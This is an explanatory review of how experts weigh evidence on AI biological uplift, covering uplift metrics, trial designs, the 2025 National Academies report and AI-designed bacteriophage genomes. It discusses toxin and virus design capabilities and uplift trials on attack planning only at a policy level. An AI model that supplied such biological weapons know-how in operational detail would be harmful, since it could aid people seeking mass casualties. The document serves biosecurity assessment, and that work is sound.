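# How Experts Have Reviewed the Evidence on AI Biological Uplift

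## What the reviews are asked to judge and what evidence they have

AI biological uplift is how much better people do on a biological task with access to an AI system than similar people do without it. It is a concern in biosecurity, which aims to stop people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents. An AI system that helps a student learn a laboratory method or a company design a drug may also help someone who intends harm. Governments, AI developers and academics have run scattered studies to measure this uplift, and a smaller number of reviews assess the combined evidence.

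The reviews are commissioned to find out whether AI makes serious biological misuse more likely, for whom, and by how much. A 2023 US executive order directed the Department of Defense to commission the study that became the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Developers also need an answer because they have said they will add safeguards when their models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of the leading developers. OpenAI says it will track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Anthropic says it will track whether its models "significantly help" people deploy biological weapons, but neither phrase specifies how much help counts.

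### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Relative uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Absolute uplift is the first rate minus the second. If 1 person in 100 finishes a hard task with the internet alone, and 4 in 100 finish it with AI as well, relative uplift is 4 and absolute uplift is 3 percentage points. If 50 in 100 finish an easier task without AI and 75 in 100 finish it with AI, relative uplift is only 1.5 but absolute uplift is 25 points. Relative uplift is larger on the hard task even though AI added far more successes on the easier one.

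Cochrane, the organisation whose handbook guides reviews of medical trials, warns that neither number means much without the underlying rate. That rate also limits how large the ratio can be. If 66 per cent of the comparison group succeed, relative uplift cannot exceed about 1.5 however good the AI is, so a task that most people can finish unaided is poorly suited to detecting it. A Cochrane review of 35 studies found that people perceive a reduction in health risk as larger, on average, when they read it in relative terms. Readers of uplift figures probably react in the same way.

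When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite result as a warning that AI has made an incapable person capable. That reading is risky in a small trial. If each of 20 people in the comparison group had a one-in-ten chance of success, all 20 would still fail about 12% of the time. If one of 20 people with AI succeeds and none of 20 without it do, the ratio is infinite, but the usual statistical correction, which adds one half to each count, reduces it to 3. The difference in success rates is 5 percentage points and needs no correction, but it is entirely due to one person's success.

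### The baseline

The baseline is whatever the comparison group may use, most often the internet without AI. Some sources don't mention one. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, describes uplift only as an increase in a person's knowledge or skills. The organisations that run the tests also use the term differently, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ties the term to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has used it to mean the change from one model version to the next. Because these definitions differ, figures from these sources are not directly comparable.

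An early classroom exercise could not show what chatbots added because it had no baseline. In one hour, students with no scientific training used chatbots to collect information that a would-be attacker might want. As Sandbrink (2023) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, no second group tried the same thing with a search engine.

Even "internet only" covers a range of conditions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, let their comparison group use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube and read discussion forums, but not post to them. They blocked AI chatbots on both the devices and the network. This baseline was strong, since participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also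 had to keep their comparison group away from the AI summaries that Google now places above its search results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that some developers specify "2023 level online resources" to avoid this problem, but that participants can still consult a chatbot at home. If the comparison group gets help from AI summaries or chatbots, the measured uplift will be too small. The choice of baseline also affects what is measured, because a comparison with the internet of 2023 shows what AI has added in total, while a comparison with today's internet shows what a new model adds to the AI already available.

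### Systems, users and stages

Reviewers deal with two kinds of AI system. A language model is a general-purpose system trained mainly on text, such as a chatbot. A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data, such as sequences or structures, to predict or design molecules or organisms. Sandbrink argued that language models could make existing knowledge available to more people, whereas design tools could extend what the most skilled people can make. RAND also treats the two separately, but the boundary between them is becoming less clear. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes systems in which a language model plans research and operates specialised software. Sandbrink expected such combinations to make advanced design accessible to more people.

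Users range from novices, who lack relevant laboratory training, to experts, who have it, but each study draws the line differently. Half of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial came from the biological sciences, though most had little laboratory experience, while Zhang and colleagues gave their written tasks to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy. People with some university biology fall between novices and experts. Chan and colleagues think this group may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. State programmes start from a high baseline, so their relative uplift may be small, but a modest improvement could matter a great deal when combined with their staff and equipment.

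An attempt to cause biological harm has four broad stages. In planning, someone chooses an aim and gathers information. In design, they work out the biology. In production, they make the material in a laboratory, and in use, they release it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so strong uplift in planning may change little if the person still can't make the material.

Much of the disagreement concerns production. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that controls on fissile material can hold back a nuclear programme, whereas biological threats start from things abundant in nature, and the skill to carry out complex procedures is among the main barriers. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. Sandbrink divides it into three types. He expected AI assistants to help little with somatic tacit knowledge, which is learned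 only by doing, such as how a laboratory instrument feels in the hand. He thought they might help more with "weak" tacit knowledge, the small adjustments that a practitioner could explain but nobody has recorded, and with "communal" tacit knowledge, which arises where several specialisms meet. His example of tacit knowledge as a barrier is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose biological weapons effort failed although its lead scientist held a doctorate in virology.

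### Kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. It measures what the model can do by itself, and evaluators can easily repeat it at each release. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses laboratory troubleshooting questions, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions within their own specialities. No user takes part, so the score doesn't measure whether a novice would know what to ask or could act on the reply. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who had the models' help. Benchmarks also go out of date through saturation, when models score so high that the test no longer separates them.

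In written-plan exercises, participants with and without AI work on paper towards a hypothetical attack, and assessors mark what they produce. RAND compared the viability of attack plans in this way. OpenAI tested how accurately 100 participants could answer questions about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with the internet alone. These exercises cover planning and part of design. Because nobody carries out the plans, the marks depend on the assessors' opinion of what would work.

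An uplift trial compares people who have AI access with people who do not, and some trials take place entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues set eight groups of biology tasks, allowed up to 13 hours for the longest, and let the AI group switch freely among several models. Such a trial includes the back-and-forth between user and model, which benchmarks miss. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that the AI also attempt the tasks alone, to show whether the person contributed anything beyond passing on its answers. Computer-based trials do not test physical work. Their tasks also come already framed and with a correct answer, advantages that a real attacker would lack.

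Uplift trials in a wet lab, where people physically handle biological materials, come closest to production. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 153 novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attempted five tasks that stood in for a longer laboratory process. They were given goals without instructions and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. This measures whether people can do the work, including the somatic skill it requires. But the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory, and the trial did not test acquiring materials covertly, scaling up or use. Few people in either group finished, which also makes it hard to distinguish a moderate benefit from none. Cost and time limit these trials too. Earlier public studies of hands-on work were short or had ten participants or fewer, and the models that Hong and colleagues tested in the summer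 of 2025 had successors by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

In expert red-teaming, specialists look for weaknesses in a model by trying to draw dangerous answers out of it, usually before release. The developer summarises the results in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. Red-teaming can show that a model will produce harmful material under pressure. Vaccaro and colleagues object that it tends not to test whether a user could do something with that material, and that reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could find by ordinary search. They similarly object that expert rating assesses a model's answers without observing their effect on a user. Google, for example, asked specialists to judge a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions.

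Forecasts reach past the systems that anyone can test today. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, combined published studies with the views of 21 experts, whom it consulted in late 2025, to predict capabilities over the following three years. A forecast of this kind records informed belief, and another panel might believe something else. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical alternative for new models, which estimates uplift as a weighted sum of benchmark scores:

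U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is relative uplift, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each weight β comes from earlier human trials. This method would save months of work per model. But setting the weights requires a good number of comparable trials, and few exist.

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from these methods because the methods measure such different things. For the same reason, a reviewer has to grade the kinds of evidence before weighing them together.

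### The main reviews

The reviews follow different procedures. A narrative review covers studies that its author chose by judgement, while a systematic review finds and selects studies using a procedure fixed in advance. A consensus study reports findings that an appointed expert committee has agreed on. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also send their consensus studies to independent reviewers. Their 2018 study, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, set out a framework that readers can use alongside the 2025 report.

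Two other entries come from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Rose, Moulange and colleagues wrote its 2024 report *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse*. The Centre then worked with RAND on the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, describes the index as a structured framework for assessing such tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, covers biological misuse as one of several risks of general-purpose AI.

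| Date | Author or title | Sponsor or publishing body | Type | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | National Academies | National Academies (publisher) | Consensus study | How should one assess the biodefence concerns that synthetic biology raises? |
| 2023 | Sandbrink | University of Oxford; Open Philanthropy funded the author's doctoral research | Narrative review | How do the risks of language models differ from those of biological design tools? |
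| July 2024 | Rose and colleagues | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Think-tank report | How will AI affect biological misuse in the near term? |
| 2025 | National Academies | US Department of Defense, Army Research Office and National Academy of Sciences | Consensus study | How could biological AI tools and data increase or reduce biosecurity risk, above all from transmissible threats? |
| 2025 | Global Risk Index | Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND | Structured assessment of tools | How do biological AI tools compare in capability, misuse potential, accessibility and maturity? |
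| Late 2025 (expert interviews) | NTI | NTI | Horizon scan | What will AI be able to do in biology over the next three years? |
| 2026 | *International AI Safety Report* | UK government (publisher) | Narrative review by an international expert group | What can general-purpose AI do, what risks does it bring, and how can people manage them? |
| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | University of Texas at Austin (authors' institution) | Narrative review | Which threats could AI create along the path from information to release, and which safeguards fit them? |
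| Updated November 2026 | Congressional Research Service | US Congress | Legislative briefing | Are current federal policies and oversight sufficient where AI meets biology? |

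## Setting the scope: the National Academies report on biological AI tools

A review can support conclusions only about the systems, threats and evidence it covers. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, which the National Academies published in March 2025, sets narrow limits and explains them. It assesses what biological AI tools can design, but it excludes chatbots and does not estimate how likely an attack is. A reader who misses those limits may take the report as reassurance about systems it does not cover.

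### The committee's remit

The National Academies study arose from Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, which required it to assess how AI could increase biosecurity risks, "including risks from generative AI trained on biological data", and how AI could reduce them. The study also had to consider the national security implications of training such models on datasets the US government holds, especially data about pathogens. At a public briefing in June 2024, officials from the White House and the Department of Defense, which sponsored the study, asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks.

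The order's wording did not rule out chatbots, since it listed generative AI trained on biological data as only one thing to include. The study description then narrowed the subject to transmissible threats that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, and the committee interpreted its task as covering tools trained on biological data. It excluded general-purpose language models, naming ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama as examples, but included language models trained or fine-tuned on biological data. The committee also considered how general-purpose models might one day serve as assistants that operate biological software.

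The committee's charge required it to consider only epidemics and pandemics, but it also looked at threats with local effects, such as toxins, which do not spread from person to person. This led to the report's one clear finding that existing tools can design something harmful. Without that finding, the report's conclusions would have been almost entirely about what the tools could not do.

Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan and Lynda Stuart of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design co-chaired the National Academies committee, which read the published literature and heard from outside experts, including at three public meetings between August and October 2024. The committee used no classified material, so outsiders can check the report's sources. However, it could not consider secret intelligence about hostile programmes or any classified tests of AI models,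 of the kind the White House told agencies to plan in October 2024. The committee therefore stated that it did not intend the report as a threat assessment.

### Added capability and the 2018 framework

The committee used the symbol ∆AI for the difference between what people can do with biological AI tools and what they could do by other means. Researchers already have methods that predict some individual traits of pathogens without AI, so an AI tool that only matches those methods adds little.

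∆AI is the committee's expert judgement about published work, not a calculated quantity. The committee ran no trial comparing people with and without the tools, so ∆AI is not a relative or absolute uplift of the kind a trial reports.

The National Academies committee used the design-build-test-learn cycle to decide where AI makes a difference. The cycle is a standard description of work in synthetic biology, the engineering of living systems. Researchers turn an idea into a design, often with computer models, build the design as physical material, test whether it behaves as expected, and use the results to improve the next design. Most projects repeat the cycle many times.

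The committee judged ∆AI to be largest in forming ideas and in design. In drug discovery, for example, AI tools can propose thousands of candidate molecules in days, a task that would probably take researchers years. The tools can also help people learn from experimental data. They help less with building and testing, which require physical work. Automated laboratories, known as foundries, can speed this up, but the committee found that existing ones usually serve a single purpose and need a lot of money and human labour. It regarded a laboratory that could run the whole cycle by itself as a future capability.

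The cycle ends with a working biological product. It does not cover who would want to misuse the product, whether they could turn it into a weapon, or how well a society could respond. For those questions, the 2025 National Academies committee referred readers to the framework in the 2018 study, in which an analyst considers four factors before deciding how concerned to be about a new capability. The committee covered some of these factors more thoroughly than others.

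| Factor in the 2018 framework | What an analyst considers | What the 2025 committee covered |
|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | How readily people can apply the technique | Its main subject, for design tools |
| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery, expected casualties and the predictability of the results | Production in outline; AI tools that might help with delivery were out of scope |
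| Requirements of actors | The expertise and resources that an attacker would need | A brief discussion, noting that misuse of current tools takes some expertise |
| Potential for mitigation | How well others could prevent an attack or limit the harm | Screening of DNA orders, disease surveillance, and faster development of vaccines and treatments |

A technical advance may change only one factor. For instance, a new design tool could make a technique easier to use without changing an attacker's need for equipment. Because the committee concentrated on the first factor, its findings are one input to a judgement of risk. It acknowledged that a formal risk assessment would also have to consider intent.

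### Three verdicts on design

The National Academies committee gave separate verdicts on three harmful applications, in rising order of biological complexity.

The simplest task the committee considered was designing biomolecules, such as proteins and toxins. It found that available tools can already design and redesign toxins, largely because good data exist. Laboratories have measured protein structures for decades and deposited them in a public database, and AlphaFold, the best-known structure prediction model, was trained on about 200,000 of them. Protein structure is also unusually convenient to predict because researchers can measure the same shape they want to predict. The committee still saw limits. Current models satisfy only some of the many requirements a molecule may need to meet at once. They also represent moving molecules poorly because they were trained mostly on static structures.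 The committee expected any harm from designed biomolecules to remain local.

The committee was more guarded about whether AI tools could help modify existing pathogens to make them more virulent. It wrote that available tools "may be capable" of modelling very specific features related to virulence, but that several problems limit their performance. Datasets are small and inconsistent, and they often contain errors. Virulence also depends on many interacting parts of the pathogen, on the host and on the environment, and it can change over time. A large collection of genetic sequences does not solve this, because a model can learn little about what a change would do from sequences without measured traits. Laboratories deposited more than 15 million sequences of the COVID-19 virus in one repository, but researchers had measured the relevant traits for only a small fraction of them.

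The National Academies committee supported this verdict with an example from medicine. Researchers do have data linking sequences to the types of cell a virus enters for one group of harmless viruses that doctors use to carry gene therapies. Even so, they could not simply ask a model for a carrier that would reach a chosen tissue. They used AI to generate many candidates and then narrowed them down through repeated laboratory testing. The example is good evidence because it comes from a well-funded field with better data than most.

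The committee wrote that no available tool could perform the third application, designing a virus from nothing (*de novo*), and that no dataset suitable for training such a tool was known to exist. A designer would have to predict the virus's structure and its ability to cause disease and spread, all of which depend on interactions with the host. Human viruses have evolved these traits over hundreds of thousands of years, and many viruses tolerate few changes to their genomes. The committee nevertheless judged that *de novo* design, if achieved, would be the capability that added most to the risk of an epidemic or pandemic.

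The committee also speculated that the behaviour of new viruses might remain unpredictable even with the best AI and the fastest computers. It compared viral evolution to the weather, where a tiny difference at the start can produce a completely different outcome. If so, better data would not remove the obstacle. But this argument applies mainly to exact prediction. A team that can generate and test many candidates doesn't need to know in advance which one will work.

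### From a design to a physical product

All three verdicts concern designs on a computer, which are harmless until someone physically makes them. The National Academies committee concluded that biological AI tools do not necessarily make that step easier. The Congressional Research Service takes a similar view and adds that people would have to make and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it had any value beyond the model's prediction.

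The National Academies committee's argument about physical production is stronger for viruses than for proteins. In discussing the use of AI to develop treatments, the committee observed that production is much less of a bottleneck for a single protein than for something as complex as a virus. It made this comparison to explain why AI could speed up the development of antibody treatments, and noted that toxin design is similar. The production barrier is therefore lowest for the kind of molecule that AI tools already design well. Anyone quoting the committee's general statement about production should specify the application, particularly since specialists dispute how much protection the physical barriers give.

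Production is another point at which to intervene, because many laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, and most large suppliers check both the customer and the order. The committee called these checks important but imperfect, because they will not deter every malicious actor and may fail to recognise some AI-generated designs. It recommended research into better screening, including screening that uses AI.

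### The "if-then" strategy

The National Academies committee knew that its conclusions would become outdated. It recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI, adopt an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies decide in advance which developments would justify a new assessment and then watch for them. In one of the committee's examples, if clear associations between viral sequences and measures of virulence become known, agencies should evaluate whether AI models can use them to predict or design virulence.

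This example starts with a dataset because the committee regarded data as the leading indicator of new capabilities. AlphaFold was possible only because the protein database existed. Similarly, a large, reliable dataset on how viruses spread would be an early sign that someone could train a model to predict transmission. Simulations can also produce training data, so agencies would need to watch for artificial datasets as well as laboratory ones. However, models sometimes get worse when they are trained on other models' output.

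The committee wanted model capabilities, as well as data, to trigger reassessment. Agencies would set benchmarks for those capabilities and thresholds that would start risk assessment and mitigation once a model passed them. The committee named four developments to monitor: models that accurately predict transmissibility and disease, AI design of fully replicating infectious agents, designs that no longer need laboratory testing, and better automated laboratories. Each reassessment would also consider all four factors of the 2018 framework, so a new capability alone would not determine the result.

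*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, welcomes the strategy as a pragmatic alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. The strategy's practical weakness is that the committee gave examples of triggers without numbers. The committee acknowledged that nobody has a method for determining how much data a model needs, and it did not define how accurate a prediction or how reliable a design would have to be. Agencies would have to settle these points before they could tell whether a threshold had been crossed.

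### AI-generated viral genomes

A study published in *Science* in August 2026 bears directly on the committee's conclusion about designing a virus. King and colleagues used generative AI to design the complete genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to the journal summaries in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models were trained on millions of natural genomes. Laboratory tests confirmed that 16 of the designs worked, and the working genomes varied in sequence and structure. A mixture of the new viruses also overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural one. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* names the models as Evo 1 and Evo 2, which process DNA sequences much as a chatbot processes text. Both are biological AI tools, so they fall within the committee's scope.

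The committee had written in its summary that no available tool could design a virus *de novo* and that no suitable training data were known to exist. Both statements are now hard to maintain, at least for bacteriophages. In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke concluded that people can now compose viral genomes with generative AI but lack the governance to guide its use safely.

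In its formal conclusion, which was narrower than its summary, the National Academies committee said that the tools could not design and build transmissible agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential". The new result does not contradict that. The host of RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) pointed out that the viruses infect bacteria, not humans, though she called the experiment a powerful warning sign. A bacteriophage can work without causing disease in people or spreading between them, and the committee had found the data lacking for those two abilities. The experiment also supports the committee's view of testing, since the team had to make its designs in a laboratory to find out which worked.

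Some would also dispute whether the genomes count as *de novo* designs. The committee described *de novo* design as working without an existing example, but these models had learned from a vast number of natural ones. The War on the Rocks article *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* acknowledges that laboratories have already grown AI-designed viruses, but maintains that AI cannot invent wholly new ones.

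The same writer is more worried than the committee about changes to existing viruses, arguing that AI tools already outperform experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter a virus's properties. The main example is a biotechnology company that used AI to redesign a harmless gene-therapy carrier, which then delivered DNA to its target tissue in mice far more effectively. This suggests progress since the committee described how hard it is to redesign such carriers. But the article relies on a company press release, and the work took months of development, which is consistent with the committee's account of repeated design and testing. The work shows what a company with laboratories and animal facilities can do, but it is weaker evidence of what people with fewer resources can do.

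The bacteriophage result also shows that the conditions in the "if-then" strategy can be hard to apply. In another of the committee's examples, agencies should assess the risk of bioweapon development if AI models could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". Bacteriophages replicate, and the example is not restricted to viruses that infect humans, so whether the result meets the condition depends on the word "predictably". The committee set no success rate for this, but on a cautious reading the assessment is now due. The result also suggests that agencies cannot rely on new datasets alone for warning. The models learned from natural genomes, which researchers had been collecting for years, so an agency that watched only for new data linking sequences to disease could have missed the new capability.

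### Surveys of tools and their safeguards

The committee assessed what the most capable tools could do, but did not count how many tools could be misused or how many had safeguards. Two later surveys, both cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give such figures. The Global Risk Index rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. The other survey found that 3 per cent of 375 tools, or about 11, had any safeguard.

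The 23 per cent figure applies only to leading tools, not to all biological AI tools. A rating of misuse potential is also a broader and less demanding test than the committee's question about pandemic viruses. A tool that designs toxins well could receive a high rating, and the committee had already accepted that such tools exist. The survey therefore adds to the report's first verdict but does not overturn its third.

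The 3 per cent figure also needs care, because many biological AI tools have little potential for harm and their lack of safeguards is no cause for alarm. The share of high-risk tools that have safeguards would be more informative, but it cannot be calculated from these two percentages because the surveys covered different sets of tools.

The low figure is still a problem for the "if-then" strategy, which depends on agencies being able to act once they notice a new capability. If developers have already released a tool without controls, and people have downloaded it, an assessment will come too late to restrict access. The National Academies committee was cautious about safeguards because they can obstruct useful work. Vaccine researchers told the committee that AlphaFold 3's developers had at first barred them from using the model on a virus, and that they waited several weeks for access.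 The committee also noted that removing data on dangerous agents from a model's training may make the model worse at vaccine design. These are reasons to choose safeguards carefully, and they are strongest for tools that could do little harm.

### Why the report is not evidence about chatbots

The National Academies committee listed the early chatbot studies, including the classroom exercise, RAND's comparison of attack plans and OpenAI's test with GPT-4, but set them aside as out of scope. The committee did not weigh these studies, so it made no finding that chatbot uplift is low, and its report is not evidence that chatbots are safe.

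Some passages in the report could mislead a reader looking for a quotation. In its chapter on the design cycle, the National Academies committee wrote, citing research from 2024, that language models could not reason well. It also wrote that the students in the classroom exercise may have put the information they wanted into their own prompts. That criticism of the exercise is reasonable, but both remarks are background to a discussion of scientific software, and they describe systems that developers have since replaced several times. The committee itself added that the models' reasoning was improving.

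The finding about physical production does not apply to chatbots either. Unlike a tool that only proposes protein sequences, a chatbot can suggest why an experiment failed, explain a method or tell a beginner what to try next. The committee's conclusions about design tools cannot show whether such advice helps people do laboratory work. That requires uplift trials like that of Hong and colleagues. The committee did consider that future AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, might reduce the tacit knowledge an attacker would need.

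The report does not support the opposite claim, that chatbots are dangerous. An accurate citation would state the type of tool, the type of threat and the date. For example, a reviewer could write that in March 2025 a National Academies committee judged available biological AI tools unable to design a new virus with pandemic potential, and did not assess general-purpose chatbots.

### The follow-on study

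The National Academies are now working on a second study with a wider scope, *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development, is paying for it. According to the project page, the study committee will examine current and emerging AI models and other biotechnologies, identify ways to use them in developing vaccines and treatments, and recommend how to manage the risks. It will also look for gaps in oversight and give developers guidance on preventing misuse. Ann Arvin, a Stanford virologist, chairs the committee. The National Academies listed its seventh meeting for 17 September 2026.

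This time the committee's task explicitly includes language models as well as biological AI tools. But it lists language models as examples of AI that could help develop medical countermeasures, while the parts about risk refer to AI models in general. The committee could therefore assess chatbot uplift, but it is not required to. Its main purpose is to improve preparedness, so it may not reach the conclusion about chatbots that the 2025 report lacks.

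To inform the study, the National Academy of Medicine, one of the three National Academies, held a workshop called *Preparing for a Future of AI-Enabled Biology* on 11 and 12 August 2026. The programme extended well beyond design. Speakers discussed real-world attackers and the constraints on them, where new risks could arise between model development and deployment, and what might become possible in the next decade. The planning committee included people from OpenAI and from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models. When it announced the event, the academy said that participants would try to separate what is technically possible from what is likely in practice. According to the National Academy of Medicine (2026) agenda, the organisers also wanted to find out where experts agreed and disagreed.

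The National Academies have promised a short set of proceedings from the workshop. In early November 2026 the study was still listed as in progress, and by late that month the workshop page had agendas to download but no proceedings. Reviewers should give the proceedings less weight than the consensus report that will follow, because the National Academy of Medicine notes that statements at the workshop represent only the individuals who made them. A claim in the proceedings may therefore be one speaker's opinion, which the committee could later reject.

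## Finding and grading the studies

After settling the scope, a reviewer has to find the studies, decide which to include and judge how much weight to give each. Two literature reviews show how much depends on these choices. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) concluded that AI posed no immediate biological risk. A narrative review self-published online in May 2026 concluded that uplift exists but does not yet make people capable of a credible attack.

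### Searching

The most careful reviewers write a protocol before they start, listing their search terms, inclusion rules and planned analysis. They register it by depositing a dated copy in a public archive, so readers can check whether the rules changed after the reviewers had seen the studies. Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the general web found no systematic review of AI biological uplift with a registered protocol. One may exist elsewhere, but it is not among the main reviews.

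Researchers in neighbouring fields do register reviews of AI. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* had a registered protocol, which was later published after peer review. Its reviewers searched seven databases and search engines, repeated the search a year later, and had two people independently screen every record. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Terrorism* is a systematic review closer to biosecurity, but it covers terrorist organisations' use of AI in general.

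The nearest equivalent in biology is Undheim's (2024) *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, which concerns governance rather than uplift. Undheim broadly followed PRISMA, a standard set of guidelines for reporting systematic reviews, and narrowed 653 abstracts to 204 sources. He mentions no registration in his methods section. He added search terms as he went, and acknowledged that anyone repeating the search might get slightly different results. His stated research goal was to show that early warning systems would still leave reasonable room for innovation. A reviewer who sets out to show something may favour sources that support it, even if the review is registered.

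Search results depend heavily on wording. Undheim got 97 results on Google Scholar when he combined "generative AI" with "synthetic biology" and "governance", and 5,880 when he replaced "generative AI" with "AI". Uplift is even harder to search for because authors use different words for it. A search of titles and abstracts for "uplift" alone would miss the largest public wet-lab trial, by Hong and colleagues, because neither its title nor its abstract contains the word. Adding "assistance", "novice" or "randomised" would catch more studies, but also many irrelevant ones.

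Reviewers must also choose where to look. Databases such as PubMed and Scopus cover journals well and make searches easy to repeat. But most uplift studies appear as preprints, which authors post before peer review, or as think-tank reports and system cards, so reviewers also need to search preprint servers and developers' websites. They can also follow references backwards and forwards from known papers. This finds studies with unusual wording but may keep the search within one circle of authors. Peppin and colleagues noticed that researchers in AI safety and in established biorisk management seldom cited each other.

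The May 2026 reviewer searched Google Scholar, read system cards from the main developers, and then asked Claude, ChatGPT and the AI literature search tool Undermind for more papers. AI tools can find relevant studies that don't contain the expected keywords. However, nobody can repeat the search exactly once the models change, and the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT wrote some of the studies in this field. AI search works best as a supplement to conventional searches, with the prompts and dates recorded. Even *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, a registered review of AI-assisted reviewing in health research, used a search of three databases followed by a manual check of reference lists.

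### Inclusion rules

To be eligible for a review of how much AI helps people, a study needs human participants and a comparison group. The May 2026 reviewer included any paper that measured uplift against a control. Applied strictly, this rule excludes the early classroom exercise, which had no baseline. Peppin and colleagues included that exercise and criticised it. The strict rule keeps out results that nobody can interpret, but including a weak study is useful when policymakers already cite it and need to know what is wrong with it.

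Reviewers who require studies to have a control must also define what counts as one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether a pre-release version of the developer's model, Beam, gave novices more help than another model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. Participants did not know which model they were using, which strengthens the design. However, comparing two AI models cannot show how much either helps beyond what the internet already provides. The developer nevertheless concluded that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift", and cited the small sample and an outlier as reasons for not concluding more. But these are reasons to be unsure whether uplift exists. A reviewer could include the trial as evidence on how the two models compare, but should exclude it from any estimate of uplift over the internet.

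It is usually better to record the model's date and the sample size than to exclude a study because its model is old or its sample is small. Results from old models are weak evidence about current risk, but they can still show how uplift changes over time and which trial designs work. Small trials can contribute to a combined estimate if their authors report the full results.

Rules sometimes need to change during a review. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* reports changes to its registered rules. The reviewers decided to accept conference papers and letters because AI research moves so fast, and they dropped a restriction on the size of the models. Reporting the changes lets readers decide whether the reasons were good.

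### Unpublished and developer-written reports

Many of the studies are grey literature, which *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* defines as work that governments, academics or businesses produce without peer review. Reviewers can exclude such work. *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, for example, accepted journal articles but no conference papers, abstracts or reviews. Reviewers then don't have to judge work that nobody has checked independently, but excluding grey literature from a review of uplift would remove almost everything, including OpenAI's and RAND's studies.

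The opposite approach is to include any report that seems good enough. Undheim accepted reports from government agencies, think tanks and consulting firms if he judged them high quality. This keeps important evidence in the review but gives the reviewer's opinions a lot of influence, because a report with an unwelcome conclusion can easily seem low quality.

A better approach is to include grey literature under the same written rules as everything else, label it, and check whether the conclusion changes without it. Developer-written reports need their own label because developers have an interest in the result, choose what to release, and often omit details reviewers need. The May 2026 reviewer noted that Meta's documentation for one of its Llama 4 models mentions a novice uplift trial but gives no results. A reviewer should list such a trial as completed but unreported, since leaving it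 out would make the available results look complete.

Labels should also record who helped run each study. Peppin and colleagues noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four language-model studies they tabulated. If the contractor's tasks or marking had a flaw, all three studies could share it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams.

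### Peppin and colleagues on the systems of 2024

Peppin and colleagues asked whether public evidence justified the attention governments and companies were giving to AI and biology. They examined two threat models, or accounts of how AI could lead to harm. In one, a language model gives an attacker information and helps with planning. In the other, a biological AI tool helps someone create a harmful agent. They chose these because policy discussions focused on them and one paper could not study more of them robustly. They considered whether each account was sound and whether researchers had reliable ways to test it. They described no search strategy or rules for selecting studies, so readers cannot tell which studies they might have missed.

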